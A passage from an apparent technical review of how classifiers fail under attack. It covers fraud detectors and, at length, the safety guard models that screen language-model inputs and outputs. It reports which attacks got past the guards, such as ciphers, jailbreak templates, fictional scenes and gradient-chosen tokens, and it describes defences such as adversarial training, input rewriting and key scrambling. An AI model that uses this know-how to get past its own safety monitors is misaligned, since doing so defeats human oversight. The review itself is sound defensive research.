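The most realistic rows are those where the attacker cannot control the aggregated features. In these rows, the neural network fails almost completely, while the random forest lets through 28% of the frauds. The random forest already missed 18% of ordinary frauds in that dataset, so the attacker gained very little from 4,000 attempts, and nearly 2,900 of them were refused. Against the neural network, about 240 of the first 300 attempts succeeded and 60 were refused, which many criminals would consider worthwhile.

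These success rates may underestimate those at a real bank. The researchers balanced each dataset so that half the payments were fraudulent. On the synthetic payments, the reported precision and catch rate imply that the random forest wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine payments. At that rate, the invented payment network would stop more than 400,000 customers a day. A bank would have to set a much higher threshold for flagging payments, so more fraud would get through even without an attack.

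The problem with the European data is that its features are anonymised, so the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker could control. They also ran the attack on artificial clusters of points, where it again fooled neural networks more often than random forests.

### Do attacks transfer to tree models?

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same European card payments to test whether attacks on one fraud detector also fool another. They first attacked a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, using the one-step gradient method with full access to the model's weights. Its catch rate fell from 92% to 56%. They then gave 36 successful attacks to a random forest trained on the same data, and 34 of them (94%) also fooled it.

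That figure covers only the 36 attacks that had already fooled the first model, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 98%. The test data contained about 98 frauds, so roughly a third of them fooled both models. The paper's two summaries of the random forest's ordinary performance are also inconsistent about whether it missed any fraud.

A fraudster could not make these changes directly, because the data's publishers had replaced most of the original features with 28 mathematical mixtures of them to protect customers. The attack changed each mixture by 2.2, which is larger than the original value of 22 of the 28 in the paper's worked example. It also changed the amount by only 2.2, from 19.73 to 17.53. Fok and colleagues describe the changes as subtle, but only the changes to the time and the amount are.

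The catch rate also stopped falling at 56%, however large the permitted change. Fok and colleagues suggest that very large changes may stop affecting the classification. But in a linear model the catch rate should eventually reach zero, so the plateau is one of the warning signs described earlier of a faulty test.

Evidence from network security suggests that tree-based models can be very robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a random forest and XGBoost still detected 99.8% and 99.3% of hostile traffic under the largest black-box attack. The researchers also used an exact solver, which can prove that no permitted change would evade a model, and concluded that the trees were robust within those limits. This surprised them because earlier attacks designed for trees had succeeded.

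Cartella and colleagues fooled boosted trees in every attempt on the German loan data. How well trees resist attack seems to depend on how far the harmful inputs lie from the model's cut-off points and on which features the attacker can change. A bank would have to measure both on its own data.

### What banks don't publish

Cartella and colleagues reported six acceptances out of 44, a rare public result from an attack on a working fraud detector, but they withheld every detail of the system. Lunghi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that confidentiality prevents fraud researchers from sharing results. Ant made its catch rates public, which is unusual, but they cover only the fraud that arrived during the trial and don't show what a determined attacker could achieve.

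Public data is a weak substitute for live traffic. FraudBench, *FRAUD-RLA* and *Foe for Fraud* use the same European card payments, which cover two days in September 2013 and include only 492 frauds. Simulated data keeps the meaning of each feature but can make the task much easier. With the same 0.5% limit, Ant's new model caught 83% of the fraud in a synthetic IBM dataset and 30% in live traffic.

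In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues also asked how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat. The later simulations give figures for synthetic and anonymised payments, but no bank has published a figure for its own system.

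## How safety classifiers for language models fail under attack

Unlike a fraud detector, a guard model has to rely almost entirely on text that the attacker wrote or got the language model to write. The attacker looks for a request that the language model interprets correctly but the guard misclassifies.

### Where a guard sits

A developer can place a guard at three points. An input guard checks the request before the language model processes it. This takes little compute, but the guard has to predict from the request alone whether the answer would be harmful. An output guard checks the finished answer, so it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. But the user then has to either wait for the whole answer or see text that the guard hasn't checked.

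A streaming guard avoids the wait by checking each token (a word or part of a word) as the model generates it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a family of open guards that covers all three positions. One version labels a complete request or answer, and the other labels each token as it arrives.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) compares streaming guards and counts an answer as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. Under this rule, false alarms become more likely as answers get longer. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the guard would interrupt about 4.9% of harmless 500-token answers. Errors on neighbouring tokens probably occur together, which would make the real figure lower. Even so, a streaming guard needs a much lower error rate per decision than a guard that decides once.

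### What guards learn from

Most guards are small general language models fine-tuned on labelled examples. The Qwen team used 1.19 million, some labelled by people and many generated by other models. The team produced harmful requests by giving a model keywords for each category of harm. It also generated pairs of harmful and harmless requests with similar wording, so that the guard wouldn't treat ordinary verbs as signs of danger. Larger Qwen models then voted on the labels. Training data made this way contains many explicit requests, but probably fewer that avoid the obvious words.

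Developers often train and test guards on the same public datasets. The streaming guard in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) learned from the training portions of four datasets. Its tests include unseen examples from the same four, which are similar in style to the ones it trained on.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a familiar style helps classifiers. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts. When the training and test examples came from the same datasets, the main probe had a 99.6% chance of scoring a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2%. On six datasets with official test sets, accuracy fell by 1 to 25 percentage points.

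The probe could have gained its advantage by identifying which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time, and eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts.

### Why a guard misses what the model understands

Finished guard models also seem to rely on known phrasings. In Fomin's tests, Meta's Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 3.0%.

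Some guards also receive less context than the model they protect. An AI agent receives descriptions of its tools, such as an email account, but Llama Guard can't accept these as input, so Fomin couldn't test it on attacks that exploit an agent's tools.

A guard has to run on every request, so developers usually make it much smaller than the model it protects. The Qwen3Guard models, for example, have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. A small guard may fail to decode a cipher or recognise an allusion that a larger model handles easily.

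### Public prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these, 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new, many of them presenting a harmful aim as research or business. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, at 85.3% (95% confidence interval 83.4% to 87.1%), but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

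Young suggests that the guards may have scored worse on the new prompts because they had seen the public ones in training, a problem known as contamination. The different mix of prompts could also explain at least some of the drop. Of the public prompts, 500 were harmless, and most guards got nearly all of those right. Only ten of the new prompts were harmless. A guard that caught the same share of harmful prompts in both sets would therefore score much worse on the new set.

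The results on harmful prompts can be separated out using Young's published totals. The figures for the new prompts are ranges because the totals don't show how each guard did on the ten harmless ones.

| Guard | Published accuracy, public and new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0%, 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 8.8% |
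| WildGuard-7B | 87.1%, 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% | 8.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8%, 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 12.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2%, 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1%, 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 2.7% |

Llama Guard's published 26-point drop disappears because it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. The three best guards still show a large drop. Young recommends considering Granite Guardian 3.2 5B because its accuracy fell least, but it caught only about half the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones.

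### Contamination or harder prompts?

Llama Guard caught at least as large a share of the new prompts as of the public ones, so the results can't be explained just by the new prompts being harder for every guard. About 700 of the 800 harmful public prompts came from two collections of jailbreaks, many of which had circulated online since 2022 or 2023. The guards with high scores may have learned what such jailbreaks look like without seeing the exact test prompts. A guard that hadn't learned this style would do about as well on the old jailbreaks as on the new prompts, which fits Llama Guard's results here and in Fomin's tests.

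The labels of the new prompts are also debatable. One example, from a category in which Young counted letting a prompt through as a miss, asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Another comes from a bereaved customer who wants a late refund. A shop might not want its chatbot to grant the refund, but a general safety guard has no obvious reason to block the request. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, which shows that they applied their standard consistently, but each guard was trained to a different standard.

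Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context. An operator can treat this content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and Young doesn't say which mode applied. On one public benchmark in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the 8B model's F1 score was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The new prompts are mild, so they may be especially likely to get this label.

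Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination. Familiarity with public jailbreaks and debatable labels together seem enough to explain the result, although some guards may also have memorised test prompts. In Fomin's controlled comparison, accuracy fell by at most 25 points on data from an unfamiliar source, while Qwen3Guard's catch rate in Young's study fell by at least 54 points. The studies used different classifiers, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that something besides familiarity contributed to Young's result.

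*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop and also attributes it to memorisation. A ProtectAI detector had an F1 score of 1 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and 0 on unseen prompts. But ProtectAI built the detector to find prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model processes. The unseen prompts were mostly requests for harmful content or harmless counterparts. Fomin found that the same detector caught none of the plainly harmful requests in a different collection. It therefore probably scored 0 because it was built for a different task.

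Young also found that two guards sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. The rate, estimated by an automatic check for long, conversational outputs, was 13.6% for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. Young warns that the guard itself could then produce harmful content. In most systems, though, users never see the guard's output, so the greater risk is that the surrounding software finds no label and lets the request through. An operator can prevent this by blocking or rechecking any request that gets no valid label.

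### The Joint Research Centre's tests

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a better-controlled experiment, reported in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025). The researchers altered 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 harmless ones in the same ways, and tested 13 guards and two set-ups of Mistral 7B, a general language model. They used the same harmful requests throughout, so a change of subject couldn't explain a rise in misses.

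The table shows the share of harmful requests that three of the guards missed. Where an alteration had several versions, the share is calculated as if the attacker used whichever worked best on each request.

| Alteration | Llama Guard 3 8B | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 1% | 28% |
| Typing errors in keywords | 20% | 5% | 48% |
| Disguised keywords | 32% | 4% | 64% |
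| Ciphers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Indirect wording | 32% | 6% | 49% |
| Public jailbreak templates | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Fictional scenes | 15% | 2% | 33% |
| Fictional scenes, reworded | 68% | 52% | 80% |
| Requests disguised as programming tasks | 87% | 100% | 93% |
| One added token, chosen by a gradient attack | 54% | 13% | 61% |
| Four added tokens, chosen the same way | 100% | 98% | 97% |

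Llama Guard 3 8B accounted for 56% of all guard model downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face by February 2025, so its weaknesses probably affected many services. In a test of 84 jailbreak templates, each template got only 10% of the harmful requests past it on average, but every request got past it with at least one template.

Granite Guardian's much better results on harmful requests overstate its robustness, because it also wrongly flags many harmless requests once they are altered. The version in the table flagged 1% of harmless requests in their original form, between 10% and 27% when they contained typing errors, and 92% when keywords were disguised in one particular way. An older and smaller version, Granite Guardian 3 2B, flagged every request in the fictional scenes, harmful or harmless, evidently because it had learned to react to the scenes themselves.

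Neither the 2B nor the 8B version of Granite Guardian 3 could distinguish harmful from harmless requests written in Morse code. The 2B version flagged all of them, while the 8B version passed all of them. Many general-purpose models can decode such text, so the protected model might understand a request that its safety classifier can't.

Bassani and Sanchez reworded the fictional scenes to test whether some guards had been trained on the originals. Granite Guardian 3 2B missed no harmful requests with the original wording and 98% with the new wording. Bassani and Sanchez conclude that the Granite and ShieldGemma models may have been trained on the original attack or something like it. But the new wording also got past the other guards more often, so it may be a stronger attack. The false alarms on harmless requests are more convincing evidence that the Granite models had learned the old wording.

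Across all 15 guard models, adding one token got harmful requests through 44.5% of the time. About 7% of the requests got through unchanged, so the token added about 37 percentage points. The attacker needs the guard's weights to choose the token, but anyone could download the weights of these models.

An attack that gets past an input guard may still not produce a harmful answer. The protected model may refuse, or an output guard may catch the answer, and Bassani and Sanchez tested neither possibility. They also warn against treating a guard's good results as proof of robustness, because they used only 100 very explicit harmful requests, all in English. All the guards in the study date from February 2025 or earlier. Neither this study nor Young's covered the private classifiers that leading developers use, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

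### Attacks that cause false alarms

An attacker can also try to make a guard block harmless content. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried this on four guards that screen images together with text. They slightly altered ordinary photographs, such as street scenes and pictures of household objects, to move each guard's internal representation of the photograph closer to its representations of unsafe images.

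The attacker doesn't know what a user will ask about a picture, so the researchers tested each altered picture with ten realistic requests that they hadn't used to create the attack. The table shows how often the guards wrongly flagged the pictures. Each pair of figures covers two sets of photographs.

| Guard | Each pixel changed by up to 8/255 (3.1% of its range) | Up to 16/255 (6.3%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
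| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4%, 80.5% | 82.8%, 84.3% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 77.5%, 74.0% | 79.2%, 78.7% |
| Qwen-Guard | 80.6%, 78.4% | 85.9%, 83.2% |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4%, 72.8% | 75.6%, 77.2% |

The guards flagged at most 0.4% of the same pictures before the changes. Doubling the permitted change raised the success rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points, so the smaller change was already enough for most pictures. Shi and colleagues call the alterations imperceptible, based on their own inspection and an automatic similarity measure. That measure did show a difference, which grew by half at the larger setting, so a test with human viewers would have been more convincing.

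An attacker could post such pictures on social media or in free image collections and wait for other people to use them. Someone who uploads one to an editing service gets a refusal, and rewording the request probably won't help because the picture triggers the refusal. If this happens often enough, the service becomes unreliable even though its computers are working normally.

Suppose a service handles ten million uploads a day and its guard wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 10,000. If one upload in a thousand contained an altered picture and the guard flagged 80% of those, the service would have another 8,000 false alarms a day. Its operator might then raise the threshold for flagging, which would let more harmful content through.

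An individual could face worse consequences than a single refusal. Shi and colleagues also made guards assign a particular violation, such as violent crime or sexual content, and succeeded between 77% and 81% of the time. A service that suspends accounts after several violations might punish someone for uploading a holiday photograph. A human reviewer would probably see the mistake at once if the service offered a review before closing the account.

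Ordinary users can encounter similar errors without any attack. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged 40% to 62% of harmless requests when Bassani and Sanchez added a typing error to each keyword. These false positives would most affect people who write in a second language or have difficulty spelling.

Simple image processing gives only partial protection against the altered pictures. For Llama Guard 3 Vision at the smaller setting, compressing the image reduced the attack's success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, and the most effective smoothing method reduced it to 61.4%. These attacks weren't adapted to the processing, so an attacker who expected it might succeed more often.

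The attack's main limitation is that it requires the guard's weights. Pictures altered to fool one guard fooled the other three less than 4% of the time. A service that uses an unmodified public guard is therefore much more exposed to this method than one with a private guard.

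## Hardening one classifier by training it on attacks

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a classifier, trains it on the correctly labelled attacks and then attacks the new version. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* calls this the most successful defence against adversarial examples, but rejects it for Gmail because it reduced accuracy too much. Other developers have found the loss of accuracy acceptable. Whether it is depends on which attacks they train on and how many false alarms they can tolerate.

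### The objective

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's parameters, written $\theta$, to make its average loss small. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst version of each input that an attacker could submit:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in F(x)} L(\theta; x', y)\right].$$

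The attacker solves the maximum inside the brackets by finding the change in the feasible set $F(x)$ that damages the classifier most. The developer solves the minimum outside by training the classifier to limit that damage. Because $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs, even a perfect solution could leave the classifier weak on a few of them.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two linear spam filters. The first adds up 100 weak features, each with a weight of 0.1, and on average scores spam 1.0 higher than legitimate mail. The second uses a single feature with a weight of 1 and scores spam 0.8 higher. If the scores are equally spread out, the first filter is better on ordinary mail. But a spammer who can lower every feature by 0.05 reduces the first filter's gap by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, leaving 0.5, and the second's by only 0.05, leaving 0.75. Adversarial training would therefore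 favour the second filter, and the developer would lose some accuracy on ordinary mail.

The developer can calculate the worst change exactly for a linear filter, but nobody can do this for a neural network that reads text, so the developer uses the best attack available. The network learns to resist the changes that this attack finds, which may be only a small part of all feasible changes.

### The training loop

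1. Attack the current classifier. The developer chooses which inputs to attack, which changes to allow and how long to search. Harmful inputs are enough if the only concern is evasion. If attackers also try to cause false alarms, the developer has to attack harmless inputs as well.
2. Label the results. A payment with a stolen card is still fraud after the criminal changes the amount, but a rewritten post may no longer be harmful, so someone has to check it. Wrong labels at this step teach the classifier to flag harmless posts.
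3. Mix the attacks with clean data. The mix should include harmless inputs altered in the same way. Without them, the classifier may learn to treat the disguise itself as harmful, as one Granite Guardian model evidently did with fictional scenes.
4. Retrain, then return to step 1. The old attacks targeted weaknesses that the new version may not have. Some developers generate attacks only once, before training, which is cheaper and usually goes by the name of data augmentation.
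5. After the last round, test the classifier on ordinary inputs and on fresh attacks, including a family that the training left out.

A drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs is the easiest failure to notice. The classifier may also resist the attacks it trained on but fail against others, which only testing on an attack family omitted from training will reveal. Extra harmful examples in training may raise the scores of all inputs, which can look like success even though false alarms have risen. The developer should therefore compare the old and new versions at the same false positive rate.

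More training on ordinary harmful posts does not replace the loop, and it barely helped the small models in EvoHarmBench. The benefit of training on attacks varies with the classifier's size (see the next section).

### Redwood Research's injury filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make a filter that would almost never fail. They wanted practice for situations in which a single failure could be catastrophic. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier blocked the new sentence if it introduced a physical injury to any character.

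The original classifier's training data consisted of about 166,000 labelled story excerpts, and three rounds of attacks added more. In the first round, contractors wrote examples by hand, which added 1,492. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten examples to produce another 12,514. The paraphrases needed human labels, because people judged that only 21% of them described an injury. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score, which added 4,904.

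The table shows the average time that contractors needed to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Training doubled the time attackers needed to break the classifier, but using the tool offset most of that gain. A contractor with the tool broke the hardened classifier in 26 minutes, only slightly longer than it took to break the original by hand. Some protection carried over between attacks, since the classifier became harder to break with the tool even before it was trained on any examples made with the tool.

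Performance on ordinary text hardly changed. In about 100,000 new excerpts containing 2,447 injuries, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries, and their false positive rates were 25.5% and 24.5%. Ziegler and colleagues could accept these rates because the language model wrote another sentence whenever the filter blocked one, and readers rated the results about as highly as unfiltered text. At the same rate, the invented payment network would stop nearly 2.5 million genuine payments a day.

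Failures remained partly because many of the contractors' examples were borderline, especially those written against the hardened versions, so the training data contained few plain injuries that the classifier had missed. Members of the research team used the same tool with different tactics and found more blatant failures. The researchers also retrained the classifier only once partway through each round of human attacks, so a trick could keep working for a long time. The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues thought many of its mistakes came from limited understanding. They expected a larger model to do much better but still to fail.

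The remaining failures seemed milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten examples that had fooled each version, without knowing which version each had fooled. The most severe example that fooled the original classifier revealed that a character had lost his only hand, while the most severe one that fooled the final classifier implied that a character's father had died. This is weak evidence, because there was only one rater and ten examples per version.

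Redwood Research later added a note to its announcement of the project, calling the tone "overly positive" given the somewhat weak results. The correction seems fair, because although the filter improved, a single determined person can still break it in 44 minutes, up from 20.

### Three repairs for toxicity classifiers

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, compared adversarial training, data augmentation and a repair that needs no retraining. Language models contain many attention heads, components that control how much each word affects the processing of the others. For the repair, the researchers switched off each head in turn to find those whose removal most reduced errors on attacked text.

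The experiments used two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, with 144 attention heads each. The datasets were Jigsaw, which contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen, which contains GPT-3-generated statements about minority groups. The attack replaced words using the classifier's gradient. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on ordinary text, then on attacked text.

| Classifier and data | No defence | Two heads off | Adversarial training | Data augmentation |
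| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9%, 0% | 94.7%, 66.0% | 95.0%, 42.7% | 88.7%, 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5%, 0% | 93.9%, 73.1% | 94.9%, 69.0% | 83.6%, 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3%, 0.2% | 81.4%, 29.1% | 83.2%, 35.0% | 82.9%, 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2%, 0% | 85.5%, 29.8% | 86.9%, 38.7% | 86.5%, 58.9% |

Switching off two attention heads worked best on Jigsaw, and data augmentation worked best on ToxiGen. In a separate test, switching off only one head raised accuracy on attacked text by 50 percentage points for BERT and 70 for RoBERTa on Jigsaw, but by about 24 for both on ToxiGen. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference to the Jigsaw classifiers relying largely on a single head, which the attack exploits, while the ToxiGen classifiers rely on many.

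The Jigsaw result is much less useful to a moderator than it looks, because most of the attacks had made the classifier flag harmless comments. Only about 8% of the attacked comments were toxic. Furniturewala and Zubiaga repeated the test with different shares of toxic comments, from 10% to 90%. Accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average, so we can use those results to separate the effect on toxic comments from the effect on harmless ones. The next table gives the approximate change in accuracy on Jigsaw, in percentage points, after switching off two heads.

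| Comments | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic, attacked | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, attacked | +74 | +97 |
| Toxic, ordinary | −21 | −41 |
| Harmless, ordinary | +1 | +3 |

The repair did nothing to stop evasion and made the classifiers miss many more ordinary toxic comments. It mainly made them more lenient, which also corrects false alarms. The extra misses barely affect the ordinary accuracy figures because 92% of the comments in that test were harmless. On ToxiGen, however, switching off heads improved resistance to evasion by about 13 points for BERT and 40 for RoBERTa.

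Data augmentation had the opposite problem on Jigsaw. RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary text fell to 83.6%, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 9% of the harmless comments, even if it missed every toxic one. On ToxiGen, augmentation improved accuracy under attack without any loss on ordinary text. Augmentation probably had an advantage over adversarial training there because it used word replacements like those in the test, while adversarial training made small numerical changes to the model's representation of each word.

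Adversarial training was also unstable on Jigsaw. BERT's accuracy on attacked text rose to 42.7% after three passes through the training data, then fell to 10.9% after the fourth. RoBERTa's fell from 69.0% to 12.4% after the second pass. Accuracy on ordinary text changed by less than two percentage points in both cases, so a developer tracking only that would have missed the drop. The table shows the best pass, which a developer could find only by testing against attacks after every pass.

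All these figures probably overstate the protection, because the test attacks had already fooled the original classifiers and the researchers don't seem to have tried new attacks on the repaired versions. They also attacked Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, and succeeded on 80.5% of statements. Switching off one head raised accuracy on those attacks from 3.3% to 40.6%, but they did not measure whether this made the model less accurate on ordinary text.

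### Uneven repairs across groups

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also broke the results down by the group each text mentioned, and concluded that some groups are more vulnerable to attack than others. However, they measured how much accuracy recovered after they switched off two heads. Before this repair, nearly every attack had succeeded for every group, because the sample contained only successful attacks.

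The recovery varied by group. For BERT on ToxiGen, accuracy on attacked statements rose by 40.6 points for those about Native Americans and by 9.8 points for those about Chinese people, the smallest gain for any group on that dataset. On Jigsaw, BERT's gains ranged from 49.7 points for comments mentioning Black people to 100 points for those mentioning intellectual or learning disabilities. Several of the largest gains, including the 100-point one, are each based on fewer than 30 comments and could easily be due to chance.

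The Jigsaw gains also come mostly from harmless comments that the attack had caused the classifiers to flag. A low figure on Jigsaw may mean that members of a group would still lose legitimate posts. ToxiGen has a more even mix of harmless and toxic text, so a low figure on it could also mean that abuse of the group still gets through. To say whom a repair had helped, a platform would need to report these two errors separately for each group, with enough examples of each.

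### Carrying changes through to a payment's history

When a fraudster changes the raw details of a payment, the aggregated features computed from them change too. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), Melo, Bravo and colleagues built a training loop that accounts for this. Most of them worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. They tested the method on about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent.

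In each round, a simulated fraudster changes raw details such as the amount, time, location or card. Software then recalculates the features that depend on them. Suppose payments on a card total $1,200 over the past hour, including the current payment of $100. If the fraudster reduces that payment to $50, the hourly total falls to $1,150. If the fraudster switches to an unused card, the count of recent payments falls to one.

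Changing the time is harder because it changes which past payments fall within the hour, and recomputing every total exactly would make training too slow. For busy merchants, Melo and colleagues used a table of typical values for each hour. For individual cards, they trained small models to predict the new values. They dropped the features that these models predicted badly, which did not significantly weaken the ordinary classifier.

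They also assigned points to each change, with advice from fraud experts, and capped each attack's total. Hiding the network address used 3 points, changing the location 4, shifting the time up to 18, altering the amount up to 26 and switching cards 49. This is closer to a fraudster's real choices than a limit on numerical distance, though the exact point values are illustrative.

The attacker could see the classifier's score and repeatedly chose the change that lowered it most. Melo and colleagues used this attack on 5% of the frauds in the training data, added trees to the boosted classifier to correct its mistakes, and repeated the process. They measured performance only at false positive rates up to 1%, so the classifier couldn't appear to improve by flagging far more payments.

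Adversarial training prevented a loss of about 30% in performance under moderate attacks. Under the strongest attacks, the ordinary classifier did no better than random guessing, while the hardened versions remained useful. On payments with no attack, hardening reduced performance by between 4% and 7%. The reduction measured during development was much smaller, about 1% in one set-up, which is a good reason to measure it again on later payments.

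Training on stronger attacks didn't always help. A classifier trained without card switches withstood small changes better than one trained on the full range, so a bank that mostly faces small changes could lose protection by training on the full range. As in FraudBench, the tests used the same types of change as the training, so they don't show how a hardened classifier would handle a tactic it wasn't trained on.

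### Why Gmail uses a secret key instead

Gmail uses a neural network, Magika, to help identify each attachment's file type and send it to the right malware scanner. An attacker who makes Magika misidentify a malicious file may get it past a scanner designed for another type. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* tested this attack on seven common formats. Researchers made Magika misidentify 90% of files by changing 13 bytes in each, and the files still worked. Google had published the same network that Gmail used, so the researchers had full access to it. With permission, they also got a malicious PDF delivered to their own Gmail account.

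The researchers then tried adversarial training on a private version of Magika, using attacks that changed up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes. Its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when it was trained on changes of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% with up to 15. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered succeeded nearly every time. A malware author has no reason to stop at 15 bytes, since many file formats have room for over a thousand harmless changes. The training therefore covered only a small part of the feasible set, and the loss of accuracy would affect millions of ordinary attachments.

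Google deployed a different defence in Magika, its file-type classifier. Before Magika classifies a file, software scrambles the bytes using a secret key and one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. The network learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. Attacks built against copies trained with other keys rarely work on it, because the same change to a file produces different scrambled bytes under each key. Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

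Against the new version, an attacker who trained 512 substitute networks and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Comparing this with the original 90% exaggerates the benefit of scrambling, because the attacker also lost access to the exact network. Simply retraining Magika from a new random start and keeping the result private reduced the success rate at 10 bytes from 90% to 35% when the attacker had one substitute. That protection weakened as the attacker trained more substitutes, whereas scrambling remained effective against hundreds of them.

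The researchers acknowledge that someone with the key and the network, or with enough queries, could still succeed. Google can replace a stolen key, which meets part of the standard that Carlini and colleagues borrowed from cryptography, but it must train a new network for each new key. The method may also be unsuitable for moderating text, because the difference between an insult and a joke is far subtler than the difference between file types. More rounds of AES significantly reduced Magika's accuracy, and the researchers suspect that even one round works only because file types differ so much.

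### Cleaning up the input

Input normalisation undoes character changes before the classifier runs, by correcting spelling, replacing look-alike letters and deleting invisible characters. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, review such methods and find that they also catch some rare synonyms. Common synonyms and rewritten sentences already look normal, so these methods leave them unchanged.

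Chai and colleagues propose a broader form of cleaning. A language model rewrites each post several times while trying to preserve its meaning. The classifier scores the original and the rewrites, then uses the average score to decide whether to flag the post. Even if an attacker has found a wording that fools the classifier, other wordings with the same meaning probably will not.

They tested this on 6,425 tweets that journalists had labelled as rumours or not. The table shows attack success rates against a BERT classifier.

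| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Cleaned by a language model | Several rewrites, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed characters | 56.9% | 50.6% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| Synonyms | 58.3% | 48.7% | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| Rephrasing by a language model | 43.6% | 39.7% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Several kinds of change | 75.0% | 63.4% | 34.5% | 31.9% |

Adversarial training helped much less than either method that used a language model. Most of the benefit seems to come from the rewriting itself. Averaging several rewrites did slightly better than an existing cleaning method on three attacks and slightly worse on the fourth. Using five different classifiers instead of one reduced the highest attack success rate from 31.9% to 19.7%.

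Chai and colleagues also give a formula for the benefit of more rewrites. Suppose the scores for different wordings have variance $\sigma^2$ and their expected value lies on the correct side of the threshold, at a distance $\delta$ from it. With $N$ rewrites,

$$P(\text{correct decision}) \geq 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)\,\delta^2}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.3 and $\delta$ is 0.2, ten rewrites guarantee a correct decision at least 80% of the time. This assumes that errors on different wordings are independent, but a language model often repeats the same phrases, and a classifier often misreads them in the same way. If the scores have correlation 0.5, the variance of the average is about six times as large and the formula no longer guarantees anything. The formula also assumes that the expected score is on the correct side, which is doubtful for posts written by someone who is trying to change it.

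Their complete system combines rewriting with five classifiers and adversarial training. They trained it on attacks that changed characters, replaced words with synonyms or rephrased sentences, then tested it on those and on a fourth attack not used in training. The attack success rate was 10.6% for the familiar attacks and 13.2% for the new one. Without adversarial training, accuracy under attack was about four points lower in both cases, so the benefit carried over to the new attack. However, the new attack combines kinds of change already covered in training, so it is an easier test than an unfamiliar kind of change would be.

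The rewriting model also has to interpret a post correctly before it can restate it plainly, and the language model that judged posts in EvoHarmBench sometimes misinterpreted them. A model that misses a coded meaning may remove it from every rewrite, leaving the classifier with several harmless versions of a harmful post. Each post also needs an extra call to a language model, which is more practical for a guard on an expensive chatbot than for a platform with billions of comments.

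### What a certificate proves

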